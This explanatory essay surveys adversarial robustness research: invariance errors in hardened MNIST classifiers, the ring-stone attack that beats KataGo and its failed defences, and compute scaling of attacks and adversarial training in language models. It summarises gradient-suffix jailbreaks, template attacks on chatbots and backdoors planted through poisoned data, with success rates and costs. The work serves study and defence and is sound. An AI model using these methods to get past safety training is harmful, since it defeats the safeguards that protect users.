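A defence can also cause errors that clean accuracy doesn't measure. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines changes that alter what a picture shows but not how a network labels it. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A network trained to ignore changes of that size still labels the picture a 3, which is now wrong.

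To make such pictures automatically, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit on changes allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

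One network tested on these digits has a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, it provably keeps giving the digit's original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label won't change, and the label should change when the digit has become a different digit.

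A budget of 0.4 is very large, close to the 0.5 at which an attacker can turn every picture grey, but the problem also appeared at a smaller budget. Among the digits that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network hardened against changes of that size agreed on none. Even networks hardened against changes smaller than 0.1 agreed with people less often on these digits than the undefended one.

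Choosing a better budget can't fully solve this, because a norm doesn't measure what people see. Slightly brightening a whole picture can be a large change by the norm yet leave the digit recognisable, while a smaller change, such as a few well-placed strokes, can alter which digit people see. Any single limit will therefore be too small for some pictures and too large for others. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always ranked pictures as people do would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

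Ordinary tests don't reveal the fault. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so the test set contains few half-altered 3s, and every network in the comparison scored 99% on unaltered digits. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made hardened networks agree with people more often, but those hardened against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

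This could matter outside the laboratory. McAfee used tape to make a 3 on a sign look more like an 8. A sign reader trained to ignore every change of that size would resist the tape, but might also fail to tell a real 85 from a 35.

For photographs, the usual limits on changes are smaller and the problem is probably milder. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 grey levels, about three times the standard limit, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They expect the conflict to grow as networks learn to resist larger changes.

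### Whether accuracy attracts attackers

Su et al., Tsipras et al. and Yang et al. measured how easily classifiers can be fooled, not how often people try to fool them. Their results therefore don't show whether more accurate systems attract more attacks. Testing this would require counts of attempted attacks on many deployed systems, along with each system's accuracy and number of users. Operators rarely publish such counts.

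More accurate systems could plausibly attract more attacks, because an attacker gains little from fooling a system that nobody relies on. But people may also rely on an inaccurate system. Bill Swearingen targeted Flock's widely used cameras with a patterned Toyota, even though the cameras failed to read most plates correctly in Roseville. If attackers choose systems that many people use, an operator should expect more attacks as a product spreads, even if its accuracy stays the same.

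Researchers sometimes choose a target because it is strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo because it was the strongest public program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable. Although enthusiasts and professionals had relied on KataGo since 2019, nobody had previously exploited the weaknesses they found, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

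### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo is not a plain classifier, because it chooses moves, but its neural network gives each possible move a probability, much as a classifier does with labels. The network also estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, the program searches through possible continuations. The number of steps in this search, called visits, determines how carefully it plays.

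The Go program KataGo is a stricter test than an image classifier of whether high performance brings robustness. It plays far better than any human, whereas image classifiers still struggle to surpass people. An attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, rather than alter pixels. Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attack, since no one could exploit a perfect player.

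Wang and colleagues trained an opposing program by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but could not see the weights or compute gradients through them. The first version tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

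The researchers then attacked the patched program. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, well above the best human level, the attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the opponent took 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Assuming that older processor costs $1 an hour, the training would cost about $53,000.

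More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour.

The opponent wins only by exploiting this weakness. It otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, against which the trained opponent had won only 6.1% of games. This suggests that a person who understands the trick can adapt it to a new target better than the program that discovered it.

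This evidence doesn't show that stronger Go programs are more fragile than weaker ones. Wang and colleagues tried their attacks on KataGo networks from different stages of its training. An attack made for the strongest network also worked on a moderately early one but not on a very early one. An attack made for the very early network failed on both later ones. The networks had different weaknesses, and their strength didn't determine which was easier to beat.

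### Three defences, all beaten

Amateurs can learn to avoid the ring trick from a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching KataGo to do the same. For each, they trained new attackers against the defended program, as is done in adaptive attacks on image defences.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had tried the simplest defence, which was to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The program soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the defended version, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. Another attacker found a new method that needs no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't legally take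 one back.

For the next defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but not new ones.

| Program under attack | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
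|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Ring | 97.3% | 4,096 | 14% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Two gift stones | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 | under 5% |

The defences helped somewhat. The attacks that needed little compute worked best when KataGo searched little, and the newly trained attacker was much less effective when KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues also found that each extra percentage point of wins took more compute against a defended network than against an undefended one. They think it plausible that much more adversarial training could eventually make attacks require more compute than attackers have. So far, though, each new attack in the table has used about a quarter of the defended program's compute or less.

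The rings that beat the nine-round program look to a person much like the ones it trained on, differing mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular rings, but not the danger of rings in general. Hardened image classifiers fail similarly when they resist little beyond the noise they trained on.

The last defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board and so might have trouble following a ring around it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks.

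Having ruled out the design, the researchers suspect that the weakness comes from how these programs practise. A Go program improves mainly by playing copies of itself, which share its blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, building one rarely leads to a loss in practice, and the program can become far stronger than any human without learning to defend the ring.

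## Attack and defence compute as language models grow

The attackers that beat KataGo each used about a quarter of the program's training compute or less, but experiments on one Go program can't show how that share changes as models get larger. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured both attack and defence in arithmetic operations, on language models of many sizes. Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng worked on both this study and the KataGo attacks.

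Most of the models came from Pythia, an open family in which every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers turned them into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning each model on 20,000 labelled texts. The six tasks included deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive and which of two words is longer. The researchers repeated some tests on Qwen2.5, a newer family, using models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

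The main attack adds ten meaningless tokens to a text and uses the classifier's gradients to choose them. The attack succeeds if the classifier labelled the original text correctly and mislabels the altered one.

### Size alone

For models not trained to resist attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference.

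These results don't support a general link between accuracy and fragility. The largest model was more accurate than the smallest on unaltered film reviews (95.5% against 86.1%) and much harder to fool. On the word-length task, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 96.0% while resistance to attack stayed about the same. Size gave no protection against poisoned training data, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size tested.

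Larger models consistently resisted attack better in one test. It used chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 and measured how often an attack got them to answer a harmful request they had refused. These models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each safety training example.

### What extra attack compute buys

For the attacker, the pattern was much more regular. If κ is the compute spent on an attack and ρ the share of attacks that succeed, the results roughly follow

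$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where c and a depend on the model and the task. The left side is the odds of success. With a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 2% to about 4%, or one of 50% to 67%. Going from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, so it takes 49 times the compute if a = 1 and about 2,400 times if a = 0.5. Larger models usually had a smaller a, though not on every task or against every attack.

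The formula has no threshold below which attacks stop working. A defence that limits attackers to a 2% success rate at one level of compute will let more attacks through at a higher level, so a success rate means little unless the tester also states how much compute the attacker used.

Every attempt involves running the model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute in absolute terms. To compare models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues divide the attack's compute by the model's pretraining compute, which they estimate at six operations per parameter per token. For the largest Pythia model, that is 6 × 11.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.1 × 10²² operations. An attack on the spam task using a millionth of this would take about 50 seconds on the processor used as a reference for image classifiers, and cost about 4 cents at $3 an hour.

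An attack of that relative size fooled the undefended spam classifiers about half the time, but less than 10% of the time after a small amount of adversarial training. For an attacker who can use any message, the price of a successful attack on the largest model would therefore rise from about 9 cents to more than 40 cents.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of the defence, the researchers attacked 200 new texts, added the results to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers trained to resist attacks have generally become less accurate on unaltered images.

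Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took more compute, so they used more compute in total. The larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

Larger models stayed better protected when the attack changed modestly, but size did not remove the need to train against the right kind of attack. The classifiers had trained on texts with the extra tokens at the end. When the researchers put the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning, though the researchers ran that test only once per model because it was expensive.

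### When both sides double their spending

Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the defender spends D, the attacker's requirement A grows roughly as

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

If s were 1, an attacker would have to double their compute each time the defender did to keep a 2% success rate. In the experiments, s was below 1 at every model size, so for a model of fixed size, attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. If s is 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute raises what the attacker needs by only about 41%, so an attacker who also doubles succeeds more than 2% of the time.

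With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack than smaller ones, which shifted the balance in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, a large enough adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating beyond the model sizes they tested, whereas they directly measured the attacker's gain from doubling compute.

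The value of s also doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. A is the compute for attacking one text, while D is the compute the defender uses once to protect every text the classifier will read. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs about 50 attempts on average for one success, which takes about 50A of compute.

### A bill that rises while its share falls

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to examine whether defence takes more compute as models grow. Canale registered his analysis plan and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which guards against choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

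The main analysis covers the spam task, with Pythia classifiers of eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters and two training runs for each. Canale counted all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time and was still held to that level at the next test. Accuracy on unaltered messages also had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew with the number of parameters N as

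$$D \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pretraining compute grows in direct proportion to N, because every Pythia model read the same amount of text. The defence therefore needs more compute for a larger model but a smaller share of what the developer has already spent:

| Parameters | Pretraining operations | Defence as a share | Defence operations | Defence cost |
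|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.3% | 4 × 10¹⁶ | about 8 cents |
| 2.6 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ | about 0.03% | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | about $2.90 |

The shares come from Canale, and the costs assume the same processor and hourly price as before. The larger model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smaller one and costs about 34 times as much to defend, but its defence share is a tenth as large.

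For a company that pretrains its own models, the relevant figure is the defence's falling share of the total compute budget. Someone who downloads a free pretrained model does no pretraining, so for them the relevant figure is the compute needed to harden the model, which rises with model size.

Attacking a larger model also takes more compute. Howe and colleagues tested all of these classifiers against an attack of 128 steps, and the compute for each step is roughly proportional to the model's size. The compute needed to run that attack rises about 340-fold from the smallest model to the largest. This is consistent with both the shift towards the defender that Howe and colleagues found and the attacker's advantage at a fixed size, since an attacker can always run more steps.

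### How far the exponent can be trusted

The exponent stayed below 1 in every variation Canale had planned. It was 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although the interval for word length was too wide to be conclusive.

The training recipe is a larger concern. To use similar amounts of compute at every size, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the larger ones as few as five. The training attack grew stronger during each run, so it strengthened more slowly for small models. This probably inflated their compute figures and made the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest models shared one recipe and had an exponent of 0.25, but with so few models the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the matter.

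Fits to small models can also mislead when total compute is the sum of several parts. Suppose one part of the defence compute grows as N^0.4, and a second part starts at a hundredth of the first but grows as N^1.2. Over the first hundredfold increase in model size, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.47. Over the next hundredfold, the exponent is about 0.94, because the second part becomes larger than the first. Canale proves that a fit to small models always underestimates later growth for sums like this. The spam data curve slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

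All these exponents apply to one attack, used in both training and testing. When the classifiers trained on random tokens instead, none met the 10% target against the gradient attack at any point in training. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. A defender who trains against a different attack from the one they face therefore can't use this method to calculate how much compute they need to reach the target.

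Canale also found that defence depended on what the defender knew. He planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 chatbots of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, then trained them to behave safely. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every size. When the examples left out the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes. The backdoor was in a separate add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit, so a backdoor might be easier to remove with ordinary training.

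### The attacker's bill for a chatbot

Deciding whether a chatbot has given a harmful answer requires judgement, unlike a classifier's errors, which its owner can count exactly. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used a second language model as the judge and measured how much compute attackers needed against ten models. They argue that success after a fixed number of attempts is a poor measure because one attempt can use many times as much compute as another.

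They instead plot a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of attempts, up to ten, it shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations spent per request. Attacks can be compared by the average number of operations at which the curve reaches 50%. The table lists this figure, in trillions of operations, for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Tulu 3 is a family of open models released at successive stages of training.

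| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, pretraining only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
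| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack needed less than three times as much. Within ten attempts, the template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the extra compute a larger model requires by switching to a less compute-intensive method, provided it still works.

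More training didn't always increase the compute an attack needed. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after it had learned from example answers. The two later training stages, meant to improve its answers further, raised the template attack's success rate from 50% to 90% and halved the compute it needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to preference data that contained few attacks and to rewards that gave little weight to refusals.

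Safety training lowered the rewriting attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. The training used attacks written in natural language, which the gradient attack's patterns do not resemble.

The gradient attack transferred only weakly between models. Patterns made on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the rate levelled off quickly as compute on the smaller model increased.

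Several totals in the table are lower than the roughly 32 trillion operations that the judge should need to assess a single answer, according to the paper's formula. Comparisons between rows are therefore probably more reliable than the totals themselves. The judge also uses the same amount of compute whatever the target, so including it hides some of the difference between small and large models for attacks that need little compute. "Not reached" means only that ten attempts were too few, whereas the gradient attack had 128 steps in the spam data that Canale reanalysed.

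Even if the true totals were four times as high, the most expensive attack in the table would cost less than half a cent in compute. At that price, a 20-fold increase is unlikely to stop anyone with a reason to attack. Closed accounts and the time needed to find a working method probably matter more, and a count of operations includes neither.

### Longer reasoning about altered images

A defender can also spend compute while the model is in use, by letting it reason longer before it answers. Researchers at OpenAI found that this reduced the success of many text attacks. It helped much less against altered images, lowering the attack success rate against o1-v, an OpenAI model that accepts images, from 46% to 39%.

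To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If the pattern has already corrupted the model's internal description of an image, extra reasoning starts from that false description and can't restore the missing information.

The test used 200 photographs altered by up to 16 grey levels per pixel to fool other models. Each model classified them twice, first with a short answer and then after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The first three models in the table share the LLaVA design but differ in how much adversarial training they had.

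| Model | Unaltered, short | Unaltered, reasoning | Altered, short | Altered, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, lightly hardened | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA, heavily hardened | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

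The two large models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so the two groups can't be compared. Within each row, reasoning helped the hardened models about as much on altered images as on unaltered ones, while the unhardened models lost about half the benefit or more. Reasoning helped the 90-billion-parameter model classify only one more image out of 200 correctly, so its size didn't make up for the lack of hardening.

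Reasoning corrected a net 13 altered images for the ordinary LLaVA model and 22 for the heavily hardened one. McDonald and colleagues tested whether each gain could be due to chance, but the table includes no test of whether the two gains differ, so the difference between the models is less certain than it looks. A separate experiment supports their explanation. They gave a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model thousands of tokens per image, and its accuracy on the altered photographs improved significantly only after they hardened the part that processes images.

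They also tried white-box attacks, using a much cruder way to increase the model's compute. They added text to the request telling the model what to trust, and repeated part of it up to five times. With changes of up to 64 grey levels, fooling the ordinary model took an average of 6.2 gradient steps without the added text and 7.4 with five repetitions. For the heavily hardened model, the average rose from 25.4 to 63.2.

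Adding the text once produced most of that rise, bringing the number to 50.8. The further gain from repeating it was about the size of the experiment's error margins. In the main example, the text also correctly described the object in the picture, and a defender who could supply a correct description wouldn't need the classifier.

Generating up to 500 tokens of reasoning for every image, including those from honest users, takes a lot of extra compute. Unlike most defences, however, the reasoning also improves accuracy on unaltered images, so an operator may already be using it.

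With reasoning switched on, the heavily hardened LLaVA is still 9.5 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images, but 28.5 points more accurate on altered ones. By the break-even formula, the hardened model is the better choice when more than 25% of images are attacked, assuming all errors are equally bad. The threshold is 24% with short answers, so reasoning barely changed it in this test, though it made both models more accurate.
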